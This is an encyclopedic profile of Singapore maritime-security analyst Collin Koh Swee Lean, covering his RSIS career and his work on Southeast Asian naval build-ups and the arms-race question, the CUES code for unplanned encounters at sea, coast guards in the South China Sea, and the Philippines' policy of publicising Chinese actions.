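# Collin Koh Swee Lean: Career and Work on Naval Affairs and Maritime Security

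## Education, posts and present role

Collin Koh Swee Lean is a Singapore-based analyst of navies and maritime security who writes about the Indo-Pacific, mostly Southeast Asia. Koh is a senior fellow and Coordinator of Projects (Naval/Maritime Affairs) at the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS). IDSS is a research institute within the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank of Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The RSIS staff page lists Koh's areas of expertise as the build-up of maritime forces, naval arms control, the South China Sea disputes, grey-zone activity at sea, and confidence- and security-building measures. Grey-zone activity is coercion short of armed attack, such as ramming or firing water cannon. Confidence- and security-building measures are agreed steps that make accidental conflict less likely, such as hotlines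 or rules for how warships behave when they meet.

Koh is the family name. Koh's publications also appear under Koh Swee Lean Collin, Swee Lean Collin Koh and Collin S. L. Koh, so a search for only one form of the name misses some of them.

### The school and the institute

Tony Tan, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and defence minister, inaugurated IDSS in July 1996. The institute was set up to study the Asia-Pacific after the Cold War and give policymakers useful analysis, and its founding director, the former diplomat S. R. Nathan, required that research be relevant to policy. It began teaching in 1998 with a master's degree in strategic studies. In January 2007 the institute became RSIS, an autonomous school of NTU, and IDSS continued as a research centre within the school. IDSS is now the largest of the school's five centres and has ten programmes, including the two in which Koh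 has worked, military studies and maritime security.

Staff at RSIS, a think tank inside a university, write short commentaries and policy papers for officials and the public, and journal articles and book chapters for other scholars. The school also awards degrees. In its review of 2015, RSIS (2016) counted 1,410 graduates from 65 countries since 1998, only twelve of them with doctorates. It runs a regular programme for senior military officers from the region and is the secretariat for Singapore's committee in a regional security forum where academics and officials talk in a private capacity.

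The government has close ties to the school. Permanent secretaries, the top civil servants of their ministries, sit on its board of governors, and state grants match some of the money in its endowment. In September 2026, the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, gave a lecture to mark RSIS's thirtieth year. Chan argued that the school can help reduce the risk of miscalculation at a time of geopolitical tension, according to CNA's *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026). Koh's published profiles list no government post, and a fellow's commentary is not a statement of Singapore's policy. Still, Koh works at a school that began as a defence minister's initiative and that defence ministers still look to for advice, which is relevant when reading Koh on Singapore's own navy.

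### Degrees and the dissertation

Koh has an honours BEng from NTU and an MSc and a PhD from RSIS. RSIS does not list the years of the degrees.

Koh's dissertation is probably *Rethinking the Consequences of Naval Modernization in Southeast Asia: A Heuristic Approach*, from 2016. The title and year come from a Malaysian library catalogue that draws on NTU's repository. The catalogue lists the work as similar to Koh's 2014 commentary *"Smaller small navies" of Southeast Asia*, but does not give its document type. Its subject fits the descriptions of the thesis in Koh's profiles. RSIS's very full list of Koh's 2016 publications has no article, book or working paper of that name, as one would expect if the work is a thesis. The work could have been deposited in 2016 and the degree awarded in a different year. If 2016 is about right, Koh was among the first few dozen people to take a doctorate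 at the school.

The dissertation compares naval modernisation in Southeast Asia with that in the surrounding Indo-Pacific, according to the profile *Dr Collin Koh* from the National Security College at the Australian National University in Canberra. Naval modernisation means replacing or improving a navy's ships, submarines, weapons and sensors. The comparison bears on an old question in the field about whether Southeast Asian states are in an arms race, arming mainly in response to each other, or are buying for separate reasons. Someone who looks only at Southeast Asia sees several neighbours ordering submarines within a few years of one another and may well suspect a race. The wider region provides a baseline, because the same orders could look unremarkable or worse when compared with what larger navies nearby were doing over the same years.

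Koh had already made a smaller comparison in a 2013 article in the journal *India Review*, listed on Routledge's author page *Swee Lean Collin Koh*. The article compares Singapore's and Vietnam's naval cooperation with India in training and exercises, military-technical collaboration, and keeping a naval presence in the region.

After the doctorate the comparison grew into a database. It is to cover up to 18 countries in the Indo-Pacific and to hold four kinds of information on each:

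- how its naval forces have developed and how it structures them
- what its national policy discourse contains
- which confidence-building and cooperative measures it takes part in
- when it has threatened or used force at sea, or been on the receiving end

Such a collection would be valuable because it would put the four side by side. Unlike a list of ships, it could show whether the countries that arm fastest also have the most incidents, and whether countries that exercise together and keep hotlines have fewer, though it could not show which causes which. Much would depend on the coding, because governments and newspapers report incidents at sea unevenly and somebody has to decide what counts as a threat of force.

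The database project has been under way for a long time. Policy Forum's contributor page *Koh Swee Lean Collin*, which dates from when Koh held a lower rank, already describes the database as work in progress. The ANU college uses almost the same wording on a page that also mentions a 2024 book chapter. RSIS's publication list has no entry for a finished version, but this is weak evidence that the database is unfinished, because the list omits two 2023 papers on confidence-building at sea that the ANU college names.

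### From energy to navies

Koh became a naval specialist after joining RSIS. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the fullest account of the early posts on its contributor page, *Collin Koh Swee Lean*. Koh worked at the Centre for Non-Traditional Security Studies from 2008 to 2010, then at the Military Studies Programme until 2014, and then at the Maritime Security Programme. All three are parts of RSIS, and the two programmes belong to IDSS.

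"Non-traditional security" covers threats other than foreign armies, such as epidemics, food shortages, climate change and interruptions to the energy supply. Koh's subject at the centre was energy. RSIS lists an October 2008 paper on markets and governance in energy security, a March 2009 commentary on the petroleum-sharing agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and a May 2010 paper on the future of nuclear power in the ASEAN countries. Eight issues of the centre's newsletter, *NTS Alert*, published between July 2008 and March 2010, are also credited to Koh.

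Koh's main publication from this period, *Nuclear Power and Energy Security in Asia*, came out after Koh had left the centre. Koh edited it with the RSIS scholar Rajesh Basrur, and Routledge published it in 2012, the year after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The two editors wrote a chapter on where nuclear energy could go after Fukushima. A second chapter, with Kalyan Kemburi as third author, looks at nuclear energy through "human security", an approach that focuses on the safety of people rather than that of states, the focus of older security studies. Koh also co-wrote a chapter with Mely Caballero-Anthony and Sofiah Jamil that rethinks energy security along those lines, in another 2012 book, and a chapter on energy in a 2013 volume on non-traditional security in Asia. Academic books take years to come out, so these dates are a poor guide to what Koh was working on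 in 2012.

Koh moved gradually to writing about navies. Two days after the energy paper of October 2008, RSIS published his commentary on Russian arms sales and Somali piracy, and in June 2009 it published another on defence cooperation between Taiwan and Russia. The paper on nuclear power and a commentary on Asian fighter-jet programmes both came out in May 2010, and a piece on Taiwan's search for submarines followed in September. From May 2011 onwards, every RSIS commentary on the list concerns navies or security at sea.

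The change of post in 2010 explains much of this, since the Military Studies Programme is about armed forces. In those years Koh published a first substantial article on a navy, a study of Singapore's in the winter 2012 *Naval War College Review*, and co-wrote a chapter with Richard Bitzinger, Michael Raska and Kelvin Wong on China's place in the global defence economy, published in 2014. On the Routledge page Koh, writing in the first person, lists naval modernisation, naval arms control and defence diplomacy as the main interests and nuclear energy as "a secondary interest". The Lowy Institute adds naval technologies and offence-defence theory, the argument that the likelihood of war depends on whether current weapons favour the attacker or the defender.

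RSIS no longer lists energy among Koh's areas of expertise, but Koh's work on shipping touches on it. In 2014 Koh wrote about China's "Malacca dilemma", Beijing's worry that so much of China's imported oil passes through one narrow strait. In June 2026 Koh and two co-authors argued in a commentary that it is a fallacy to compare the Straits of Malacca and Singapore with Hormuz.

Much of Koh's early work at the Maritime Security Programme was routine monitoring. RSIS lists 56 issues of *Broader Horizons*, a monthly bulletin, under Koh's name, one for every month from February 2015 to September 2019. Two edited books on naval subjects, from 2017 and 2019, also date from these years, as do many of Koh's op-eds and a 2016 talk on autonomous weapons to diplomats in Geneva.

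### Ranks

Sources disagree about Koh's title because Koh has held three research ranks at RSIS and old descriptions stay online for years. Koh joined the Maritime Security Programme as an associate research fellow. The Lowy Institute's page, which gives that rank, must date from 2014 or later because it describes Koh's Military Studies years as over.

Koh was probably promoted from associate research fellow to research fellow around 2016 or 2017. *Koh Swee Lean Collin*, a contributor page on the American security news site The Cipher Brief, has "research fellow" in the heading but "associate research fellow" in the text, possibly because only the heading was updated. Koh's two articles there are from April 2016 and May 2017. Policy Forum, which ran pieces by Koh in July 2016 and January 2017, has "research fellow" throughout. A promotion at about that time would also fit a doctorate from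 2016, but no dated page confirms when it happened.

Asian Defence Technology (2023), a trade magazine, still listed Koh as a research fellow at the Maritime Security Programme in its March issue. If the magazine was up to date, Koh was promoted to senior fellow some time after that issue. The magazine also called Koh "Professor", a title that RSIS does not use for Koh. RSIS's *Manila raises stakes in regional rivalry*, a short undated notice of an article in *The Australian* that quoted Koh, gives the present title, senior fellow and coordinator. The ANU college's profile, which includes a 2024 book chapter, also uses "Senior Fellow". A biography that gives Koh's current rank as research fellow is therefore out of date.

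Nothing points to a change of post since the middle of 2026. WPS Dispatch's author page *Collin Koh*, which carries an article of 12 July 2026 on Scarborough Shoal, lists Koh as a senior fellow at IDSS. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, gave Koh's affiliation as RSIS, without a rank, when it published Koh's *'Below the threshold of war' is where Singapore's new navy patrol vessels operate* (2026) on 7 October. It did the same on 23 November with a commentary by Koh (2026) arguing that the region would be better off with no code of conduct for the South China Sea than with a weak one.

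### Teaching and outside work

Since moving to the Military Studies Programme in 2010, Koh has taught professional military education courses, which officers take during their careers, for the Singapore Armed Forces. Policy Forum gives the location as the Singapore Armed Forces Training Institute. RSIS still mentions the teaching but says Koh "has also taught" the courses, so it is unclear how much of it Koh does now.

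Koh also does some work with consultancies that advise clients on geopolitical risk. Policy Forum names two, Oxford Analytica and Wikistrat. RSIS's current biography mentions the work without naming the firms, and neither source gives the subjects or the clients. Risk consultancies typically want forecasts, which are closer to what Koh writes for newspapers than to journal articles.

Since 2024 Koh has sat on the academic advisory board of Defence Collective Singapore, a company that presents the country's defence to the public. Its plans include an army museum and a gallery on national service, and it exists to "champion our defence story", according to its *About Us* page. A deputy secretary of the defence ministry chairs its board of directors, which also includes the historian Ang Cheng Guan, an associate dean of RSIS. Koh's role concerns public history more than naval policy, but it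 is another tie to the ministry.

Koh's other affiliations are abroad. Koh became an expert associate of the ANU National Security College in 2025. The research group ROLES at the University of Tokyo has a member page, *Collin KOH Swee Lean*, which includes a biography and a list of publications but no specific role.

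## Research on naval build-ups and preventing incidents at sea

Since 2014 Koh has argued that Southeast Asian navies are building up without engaging in an arms race. Much of Koh's other research is about how to keep ships and aircraft from colliding or opening fire by mistake. The two subjects are related because, if neighbours buy warships for separate reasons, a treaty capping their fleets would do little for them, and accidents and misread intentions become the more pressing danger.

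### Submarines and the arms-race question

In January 2014 Vietnam took its first Russian-built Kilo-class submarine into service. Koh responded to talk of a "submarine race" in *Submarines in Southeast Asia* (The Diplomat, 2014). He expected the number of submarines in the region to stay roughly stable for a decade, as new ones replaced old ones. That was optimistic, since Vietnam alone was due to go from one submarine to six by 2016. The talk of a race also had some basis, because Indonesia's defence minister had said that new submarines would help the country keep up with other members of ASEAN, and Thailand had cited its neighbours' submarines when arguing for its own.

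Koh's argument about technology is stronger. In an arms race, a navy would be expected to try to match its rival's latest advantage. Singapore was the first in the region to have air-independent propulsion, which lets a conventional submarine stay submerged longer before it needs air, but its neighbours' next orders did not include it. Several navies did acquire or seek missiles that a submerged submarine can fire at ships. Koh attributed this to the market, because builders everywhere were offering such missiles with new submarines.

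Koh worried more about land-attack missiles, because a hidden submarine could use them to strike deep inside a neighbour's territory. In 2014 Koh wrote that no Southeast Asian navy was seriously considering them. By September 2016 Koh was describing Vietnam's Kilo-class submarines as armed with cruise missiles for use against ships and land targets. In a journal article that year, Koh cited Russia's strikes in Syria in late 2015 as proof that small warships and conventional submarines could hit land targets, a job once left to major navies.

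The fullest version of the argument is Koh (2016), in *An Arms Race in Southeast Asia?*, which tests the region against definitions from the academic literature. In 1971 the strategist Colin Gray set four conditions for an arms race:

- two or more parties know that they are antagonists
- each designs its forces with the other's in mind
- they compete in numbers, in quality or in both
- the increases or improvements come rapidly

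Grant Hammond's 1993 list is stricter. Its eight criteria include a named adversary, an explicit ratio of weapons to maintain, and a consistent rise in defence effort of more than 8 per cent a year. Gray thought the 8 per cent figure arbitrary and later disowned the 1971 paper as well. Barry Buzan and Eric Herring kept the term "arms race", but only for the extreme end of a range they call "arms dynamics".

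Those who saw an arms race in Southeast Asia usually pointed to military spending. The German research institute SWP (2017) reported that this spending rose by 57 per cent on average between 2006 and 2015, and that Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia more than doubled theirs in about the same period. Vietnam's arms imports grew by almost 700 per cent in a decade, according to East Asia Forum's *Is Southeast Asia really in an arms race?* (2018). The average rise in spending works out at about 5 per cent a year, well below Hammond's threshold. Doubling in ten years takes about 7 per cent a year, so the three countries that more than doubled their spending came close to the threshold or passed it.

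Koh distrusts military spending as a measure of naval build-ups. States define it differently and some conceal it, conscripts cost less than professionals, and national totals don't separate the navy's share from the army's. Koh instead considers which countries the weapons are meant to counter. Within ASEAN, governments had settled several of the worst disputes, two of them at the International Court of Justice. The last serious naval standoff between members that Koh cites was in 2009, when an Indonesian warship nearly fired on a Malaysian one. Koh calls an arms race against China a "non-starter" because China spent $214.8 billion on defence in 2015, compared with $39.7 billion for all of Southeast Asia.

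This last step depends on how "race" is defined. Koh uses it here to mean a relentless contest for advantage at any cost, but Gray's conditions do not require rivals of similar size. Vietnam meets most of those conditions. By Koh's own account, it chose its submarines, coastal missiles and strike aircraft to inflict heavy losses on China if it attacked, and it bought them quickly. However, evidence that China was arming against Vietnam in particular is missing. "One-sided arming against a much stronger neighbour" may describe the build-up better than either "race" or "modernisation".

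Koh concedes that officials use "arms race" so loosely that a careful definition has little effect on policy, and he considers the consequences of the build-up more important than its name. Statistical studies of whether arming leads to war are inconclusive. Koh emphasizes restraint, citing the 2014 standoff over a Chinese oil rig near the Paracel Islands, which lasted almost two months and ended without shots being fired. China's overwhelming force may explain that outcome just as well, a possibility he mentions and does not rule out.

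### What the submarine figures show

Nine years later, Koh (2025) compared the submarine fleets of 2019 and 2025 in *Beyond Numbers*, using the International Institute for Strategic Studies' yearly inventory. Most fleets had barely changed in size.

| Country | Submarines, 2019 to 2025 | Plans as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 to 25 | More boats of its newest class |
| India | 16 to 18 | At least 18 conventional boats (reached) and 10 nuclear-powered |
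| Myanmar | 0 to 2 | None mentioned |
| Indonesia | Steady | 10 by 2029 |
| Singapore | Steady | 6 |
| Malaysia | Steady at 2 | Second pair on hold |
| Thailand | None | 3 from China, stalled |
| Philippines | None | At least 2, on hold |

Japan's submarine fleet grew by about 4 per cent a year and India's by 2. Had Japan's grown by 8 per cent, the rate Hammond applies to defence effort as a whole, it would have reached about 32 boats. Malaysia provides the strongest evidence against a submarine race, because it has put off its second pair and is giving priority to surface ships even though neighbouring Indonesia wants ten submarines. If Malaysia revived the order, named Indonesia as the reason and set a ratio to maintain, and Indonesia then raised its own target, the pattern would look like a race by either definition.

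Gray's conditions also allow for a race in quality, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. Singapore's first submarines displaced 1,568 tonnes submerged, and its newest displace 2,200. South Korea's went from 1,350 to 3,705. Larger boats carry more weapons, and many of the new ones are quieter. At least six Asian navies have or are buying air-independent propulsion or lithium batteries, which allow bursts of higher speed under water. Indonesia's French-designed boats will have the batteries. This weakens the 2014 point that nobody had followed Singapore's lead in propulsion, although Indonesia placed its order more than a decade after Singapore's first submarine with air-independent propulsion entered service.

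Koh concluded in 2025 that there was an "underwater arms competition", but not a race "for now". Figures covering a longer period support the emphasis on quality. In *Submarine Proliferation*, slides for a defence conference, Koh (2020) counted 178 submarines in the Asia-Pacific in 1989, 234 in 1999, 200 in 2009 and 228 in 2019. The total was therefore lower in 2019 than in 1999, but the number of boats above 3,500 tonnes rose from 11 in 1989 to 71 in 2019, in a breakdown that appears to cover the same region.

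Koh made a similar argument about AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. In *AUKUS and Risks of Submarine Proliferation*, Koh argues that nuclear submarine fleets in the region began growing before the pact, mainly because countries already feared their neighbours. But Koh (2022) considers Indonesia's worries about proliferation and radioactive leaks legitimate for a country made up of islands.

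Others see more danger. In the Nikkei report *Asia's arms race*, James Stavridis, a retired American admiral and former NATO commander, says that Asia is in "a significant arms race" by almost any measure. He was speaking of the whole continent, so his remark does not contradict Koh on Southeast Asia. Richard Bitzinger, who has written with Koh, agrees that the region's purchases do not fit the theory, because the numbers are small and countries are not buying tit-for-tat. But he still finds the rearming significant because of the types of weapons.

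The most serious challenge comes from *Navigating Security Dilemmas in Indo-Pacific Waters* (Erästö, Su and Wan, 2024), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to others, who respond, and everyone ends up less safe although nobody wanted a contest. This can happen even when each navy has its own reasons for buying, so showing those reasons does not answer the challenge. SIPRI also warns of "entanglement" between nuclear and conventional forces. Ships and aircraft that hunt ordinary submarines can also find those carrying a rival's nuclear missiles, and a state afraid of losing those missiles might escalate early.

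Koh accepts part of this, since the 2025 paper warns that better submarines could lead neighbours to misread one another. The nuclear danger concerns larger powers, as no Southeast Asian state has nuclear weapons. But it could arise in Southeast Asian waters, and most states around the South China Sea have limited ability to detect submarines, according to an RSIS commentary (2025).

### Singapore's and Indonesia's navies

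Koh has also studied why individual countries buy what they do. Koh (2012), in *Seeking Balance*, examined Singapore's navy when most studies of Asian navies were about China's and other large ones. Koh found that the small navy was among the most prolific buyers of advanced technology and had matched or overtaken its counterparts in some respects. The article covers both the navy's growing reach and its efforts to build confidence with others. Singapore had published no clear plan for its fleet, so Koh worked from how the force had developed. CIMSEC's *Singapore's Fleet Modernization* recommends the article for that reason. This method is limited because a navy's purchases show its capabilities more clearly than its intentions.

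Singapore has planned a steadily more capable submarine fleet while also cooperating with other countries in the region on submarine rescue. By 2014 it had the only rescue vehicle of its kind in Southeast Asia, a small submarine that can dock with a stricken one, and it had signed rescue agreements with Indonesia in 2012 and Vietnam in 2013. In *Is There an Arms Race Among Navies in Southeast Asia?*, a commentary for the Singapore navy's fiftieth anniversary, Koh (2017) asked whether the navy's success might make other countries feel insecure. The rescue agreements are evidence of goodwill, but they give neighbours no assurance about how Singapore would use its submarines in a war.

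*What Next for the Indonesian Navy?*, a long 2015 article by Koh that RSIS lists in the journal *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, examines the navy's prospects of attaining its "Minimum Essential Force", the smallest force the government considers adequate, by 2024. By Koh's count, Indonesia's submarine fleet saw no real growth between 2019 and 2025. In March 2025 the goal of ten submarines was still four years away, and new ones had yet to arrive from France. Submarines are only one part of the plan, and progress on surface ships may have been better. Indonesia raised its defence spending by 16 per cent in 2015, but money was not the only difficulty. The navy's test firings of a Chinese-made anti-ship missile reportedly failed the following year.

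### How CUES works

Navies that refuse to limit their fleets may still agree to limit how they use them. In *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain*, Koh (2023) sorts such agreements by difficulty. Declarations of principle are the easiest because they don't restrict anyone's operations. Transparency measures, such as hotlines and notice of exercises, require real work from armed forces. Constraints, such as zones closed to warships, are the hardest because states must give up some freedom of action. Koh wrote the paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a think tank in Seoul.

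The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) is a voluntary set of procedures, mainly for communication, for naval ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly. It covers how to make contact, state intentions and keep out of each other's way. Twenty-one navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted it in April 2014, four months after the USS Cowpens had a close encounter with a Chinese warship. The code does not affect territorial claims.

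Koh and two RSIS colleagues, one of them a retired naval officer, explained and defended the code in *Incident Prevention and Mitigation in the Asia Pacific Littorals* (Ong-Webb, Koh and Miranda, 2017). They compare it with the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, which lasted because neither side wanted damaged ships, the rules were simple and naval officers understood one another. The two navies also met every year with photographs and logs to establish who had been at fault. Sam Bateman, a maritime security specialist, objected that the older agreement covered the high seas, whereas encounters in the western Pacific happen in exclusive economic zones, where states disagree about what foreign navies may do. Koh and his colleagues reply that a method of reducing risk does not have to settle such disputes, just as the 1972 agreement did not have to end the Cold War.

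There is some evidence that CUES helps. An American admiral credited it for the professional way the USS Fort Worth and a Chinese frigate conducted themselves when they met in early 2015, and the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said in 2019 that 99 per cent of interactions with Chinese forces were safe. Without a comparable figure for the years before 2014, it is impossible to tell from that percentage how much the code changed. There have also been failures. A Chinese destroyer came dangerously close to the USS Decatur in 2018, and a Chinese warship pointed a laser at an American patrol aircraft in early 2020. Koh judges the code "generally effective", but only between navies.

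CUES does not cover coast guards or maritime militia, which are fishing crews that a state organises to support its claims. In news reports from 2010 to 2022, Bec Strating, another contributor to the APLN project, found 20 incidents between military forces and 59 involving other actors, according to APLN's *What's Driving Instability in the South China Sea?*. Full compliance with the code would therefore have affected only about a quarter of these incidents. The true share may be higher, since navies can keep their encounters secret.

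### Extending the code

The 2017 working paper discusses two ways to bring in coast guards. In a "Phased Approach", governments would begin with agencies that have clearly marked ships and crews, perhaps through the existing meetings of Asian coast guard chiefs, and turn to militia later. A "Blanket Approach" would cover everyone at once. Ong-Webb and colleagues expect the phased approach to work better while disputes are worsening, because governments then want a quick success to show.

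Extending a naval code to coast guards or militia would be difficult. A navy ship can avoid an unfamiliar vessel, but a coast guard's job is to approach suspect vessels and sometimes board them. Coast guards also work under domestic law, and several in the region were still merging older agencies with different practices. Officials said they might prefer to write their own code. Including militia would be harder still, because their unclear status is useful to governments, and any agreement would first require an admission that militia exist and help to assert claims.

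The paper proposes a sequence of steps for encounters that are already going wrong. A ship announces itself by radio before the other ship is in sight, then warns the other ship off if it enters disputed or territorial waters. If they still come too close, both carry out a standard manoeuvre to separate. If a collision or an exchange of fire is imminent, they stop everything else and turn away in opposite directions. Each then goes to a "safe box", an area agreed in advance where nobody may shoot or make contact.

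Other proposals would support this routine:

- regular meetings on preventing incidents, hosted by ASEAN states that have no part in the disputes
- a safety guide for merchant ships
- pre-programmed text messages for crews who share no language
- standard drills whenever navies exercise together
- neutral ships to calm a confrontation
- voluntary position reports to a maritime information centre in Singapore

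The authors admit that warships and militia are unlikely to send such reports. Most of the list would help crews who want to avoid trouble but would do little about crews ordered to cause it.

The paper supports extending CUES to submarines and aircraft but gives few details. Governments have since taken some steps towards this. A revision of CUES in October 2018 counted submarines as naval ships, and in the same month ASEAN's defence ministers adopted guidelines for encounters between military aircraft. CUES relies on calling the other vessel, so it is still of limited use to a submarine crew trying to stay hidden. Bateman expects the secrecy of submarine operations to make remedies difficult, and an RSIS workshop report, *Submarine Acquisitions in Southeast Asia*, identifies lack of trust as the main obstacle.

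In 2025 Koh complained that most navies were preparing for rescue after a submarine accident but doing little to prevent one. The American submarine Connecticut had been in a collision in the South China Sea in 2021. Koh wants navies to consider managing underwater space to keep submarines apart. This would be more demanding than a rescue pact, because navies would have to reveal something about where their submarines will be.

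### Whether voluntary rules restrain anyone

A state that gains from confrontation can ignore a voluntary code. Koh writes in the 2023 APLN paper that parties may renege when it suits them, comply selectively or deceive. A Chinese naval officer said as much in 2014, explaining that individual countries would have to discuss where and when CUES applied. The record in the air is worse than at sea. China and the United States agreed detailed rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015, yet in May 2016 two Chinese fighters flew within 15 metres of an American reconnaissance plane, and in December 2022 another came within 20 feet (about 6 metres).

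Koh replies that imperfect measures still help and can be built upon. Years of settling disputes created enough trust among ASEAN members for the air guidelines, which their air forces generally follow. Koh also sees value in a set of principles that the coast guards of China and four Southeast Asian countries drafted with a Swiss mediation group, but grants that the principles' effect on the coast guards' behaviour is largely unknown. Koh therefore advises making do with a "hodgepodge" of arrangements and hoping that together they work.

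This answers only part of the objection. Rules for encounters help rivals that both fear an accident, as the American and Soviet navies did, but they help much less against a government that wants its ships to block or ram. Koh's own evidence suggests that such measures work best among the states that need them least because they already trust one another.

The proposed Code of Conduct for the South China Sea, which ASEAN and China have been negotiating, faces the same difficulty. In *Maritime CSBMs in the Indo-Pacific* (2023), a chapter for the American think tank Pacific Forum, Koh treats the code as effectively naval arms control and so expects the same problems of compliance, verification and enforcement. The 2018 draft text supports this expectation. All nine states that made specific proposals offered practical cooperation, but only Vietnam wanted to define "self-restraint" and, by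 Koh's reading, to make the code legally binding. China proposed a veto over joint exercises with outside countries.

In July 2023, ASEAN and China agreed to finish negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea before the autumn of 2026. Koh left open whether the code would be only an illusion of progress, as some analysts had suggested.

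## Coast guards, the South China Sea and writing for the press

CUES covers encounters between navies, but coast guards and fishing militia now carry out most confrontations in the South China Sea. Koh's main research on why governments send them is in a 2017 policy brief and a 2019 book. He edited both with Ian Bowers, a sea power specialist who was at the Royal Danish Defence College when the book came out. The two publications grew out of a two-day workshop that RSIS and the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies held in Singapore in November 2016. Koh had already raised the subject that January and March in two articles for the American magazine The National Interest. Their titles include "white hull", a term for coast guard ships, which are usually painted white.

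### Why governments send white hulls

Bowers and Koh (2017) wrote in *Navies, Coast Guards, the Maritime Community and International Stability* that coast guards were helping to fuel tensions in the East and South China Seas. They found this ironic, because coast guard ships are supposed to look less warlike than navy ships, which should make disputes easier to manage. Navies had mostly withdrawn to a reserve role, leaving civilian agencies to take the lead in pressing claims.

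Most of the two editors' examples involve China. China's coast guard blockaded Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine marines live on a rusting landing ship that their navy ran aground in 1999. Off Indonesia's Natuna Islands, a Chinese coast guard ship forced the release of a Chinese fishing boat that an Indonesian fisheries patrol was towing. During the 2014 standoff over the oil rig near the Paracels, Vietnam reported that Chinese fishing vessels had rammed its coast guard ships many times. The editors think many such crews are full-time fishermen with a part-time defence role.

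Bowers and Koh (2019) write in *Grey and White Hulls* that a warship on fisheries patrol wastes its capabilities and suggests more force than the job needs. That is a good reason for any country to have a coast guard. A coast guard also helps a government push a claim, because the other side struggles to answer an ambiguous threat. A navy that fires on a patrol ship looks like the aggressor, even if the patrol ship has been ramming fishing boats. China, Vietnam and Iran have each organised their forces so that they can use paramilitary vessels assertively.

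### How countries divide the work

The book's term for the relationship is the "navy-coastguard nexus", meaning the way a state organises its forces at sea when policing and defence overlap. It describes three models:

- One agency does nearly everything. Often this is the navy, as in New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
- A navy and a single coast guard work separately, as in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.
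- A navy works alongside several civilian or paramilitary agencies, as in China, Italy and Indonesia.

Bowers and Koh adapted their explanation of these choices from Theo Farrell's work on how the British military changes. National interests at sea, the kind of operations a country faces and imitation of others drive its choice. Resources, geography, strategic culture (the habits and values of the services) and domestic politics then shape the result. Japan and South Korea have structures close to the American one. The editors suggest that Vietnam may be copying China's combination of navy, coast guard and militia to resist China.

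China formed its coast guard in 2013 by merging most of the agencies known as the "Five Dragons". Tim Coyle's review, *An International Analysis of the Navy-Coastguard Nexus*, describes it as now the world's largest, backed by the navy in more serious confrontations and by the militia in lesser ones. China later placed it effectively under military administration. Argentina's new democracy, by contrast, moved its coast guard out of the navy's control after the Falklands war and the fall of a military government in which the navy had figured prominently. In Indonesia, political support for the armed forces' old role in civil order has frustrated the maritime security agency's attempts to simplify a crowded system.

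As these cases show, a coast guard's behaviour is hard to predict from the ministry that runs it. It seems to depend more on what the government wants from its ships. Japan's coast guard, for example, follows the American model but still regularly meets Chinese ships around the disputed Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu.

Christian Bueger (2020), a scholar of maritime security who reviewed the book for *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, called it the first major analysis of how countries split this work. He wanted more on colonial history and on pressure and aid from foreign governments. The limited attention to foreign pressure and aid weakens the point about imitation, since a country may adopt the American model out of admiration or because American help comes with it. The cases also favour larger and richer states, with no chapter on an African country or on an island state such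 as the Seychelles or Palau. Bueger notes that concepts such as "strategic culture" are broad enough to include the missing factors. But seven broad factors can describe almost any outcome after the fact and rule out very few in advance.

### Whether white hulls calm disputes

The 2017 brief reports no evidence that clashes between coast guards are more or less dangerous than clashes between navies. This finding fits poorly with the brief's introduction because it leaves unclear in what sense coast guards fuel tensions.

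The most likely answer is that coast guard encounters are more frequent, though each may be no worse than a naval one. Sending a coast guard ship is politically easier for a government than sending a destroyer, so it can do so more often and for longer. The Star's *Collision between Chinese ships expected to escalate tension in South China Sea* (2025) reports at least seven documented collisions between Chinese coast guard ships and Philippine coast guard or supply vessels from 2021 to August 2024. "Prolong" fits this record better than "calm" or "inflame", because none of the collisions started a war or brought a settlement closer.

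This is still an inference, because governments send coast guards where disputes are already tense, and nobody can observe how those disputes would have gone if warships had led instead.

Coast guards can help when governments want them to. Bowers and Koh point to the Arctic, where states with an unresolved dispute agreed on search and rescue and on oil spills, then set up a forum for their coast guards. Norway's coast guard kept its encounters stable during the Cold War by acting professionally and consistently. Asian coast guard chiefs have met for years but achieved little. Bowers and Koh add that navies often find it easier to cooperate than coast guards do, because navies do not normally enforce the law in territorial waters. They conclude that the underlying boundary disputes "can only be dealt with on land".

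Warships can also take part in grey-zone activity. When a Chinese destroyer came close to the USS Decatur in 2018, Koh suggested in the South China Morning Post that Beijing may have been trying to keep tensions from turning into an armed confrontation for which neither side was ready. On this reading, the manoeuvre was a substitute for something worse. That is plausible, but the manoeuvre was still reckless because the ships could have collided.

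### Publicising Chinese actions

In his newspaper writing, Koh looks at the problem from the weaker state's side. In June 2019, a Chinese vessel rammed a Philippine fishing boat off Reed Bank, and Philippine officials gave confusing accounts of the incident. Koh argued in *Could Manila's flip-flopping over Reed Bank make Beijing more aggressive?*, published that July, that a state's reaction to one grey-zone encounter can strongly affect the next.

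The Philippine government's response became clearer under President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. After a Chinese ship pointed a laser at a Philippine one in February 2023, the government began publicising such incidents, a policy known as "assertive transparency". It aimed to strengthen resilience at home, win support abroad and damage China's reputation. Some people warned that China might retaliate economically, for example by pulling out investment. The president of the exporters' confederation said some potential Chinese investors had become "jittery".

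Koh tested such warnings against official statistics in *No China Backlash, So Far*, published by early December 2023 on Fulcrum, the commentary site of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. China's share of Philippine trade rose from below 20 per cent in February to above 20 per cent in September, despite a water-cannon incident at Second Thomas Shoal in August. Its share of approved foreign investment was only 0.07 per cent in the year's first quarter, but it reached 0.38 per cent by the second and 6.76 per cent by the third. In October, two Chinese makers of renewable-energy equipment committed a combined $4 billion. Koh judged the policy "generally successful" and suggested that other Southeast Asian claimants could adopt it.

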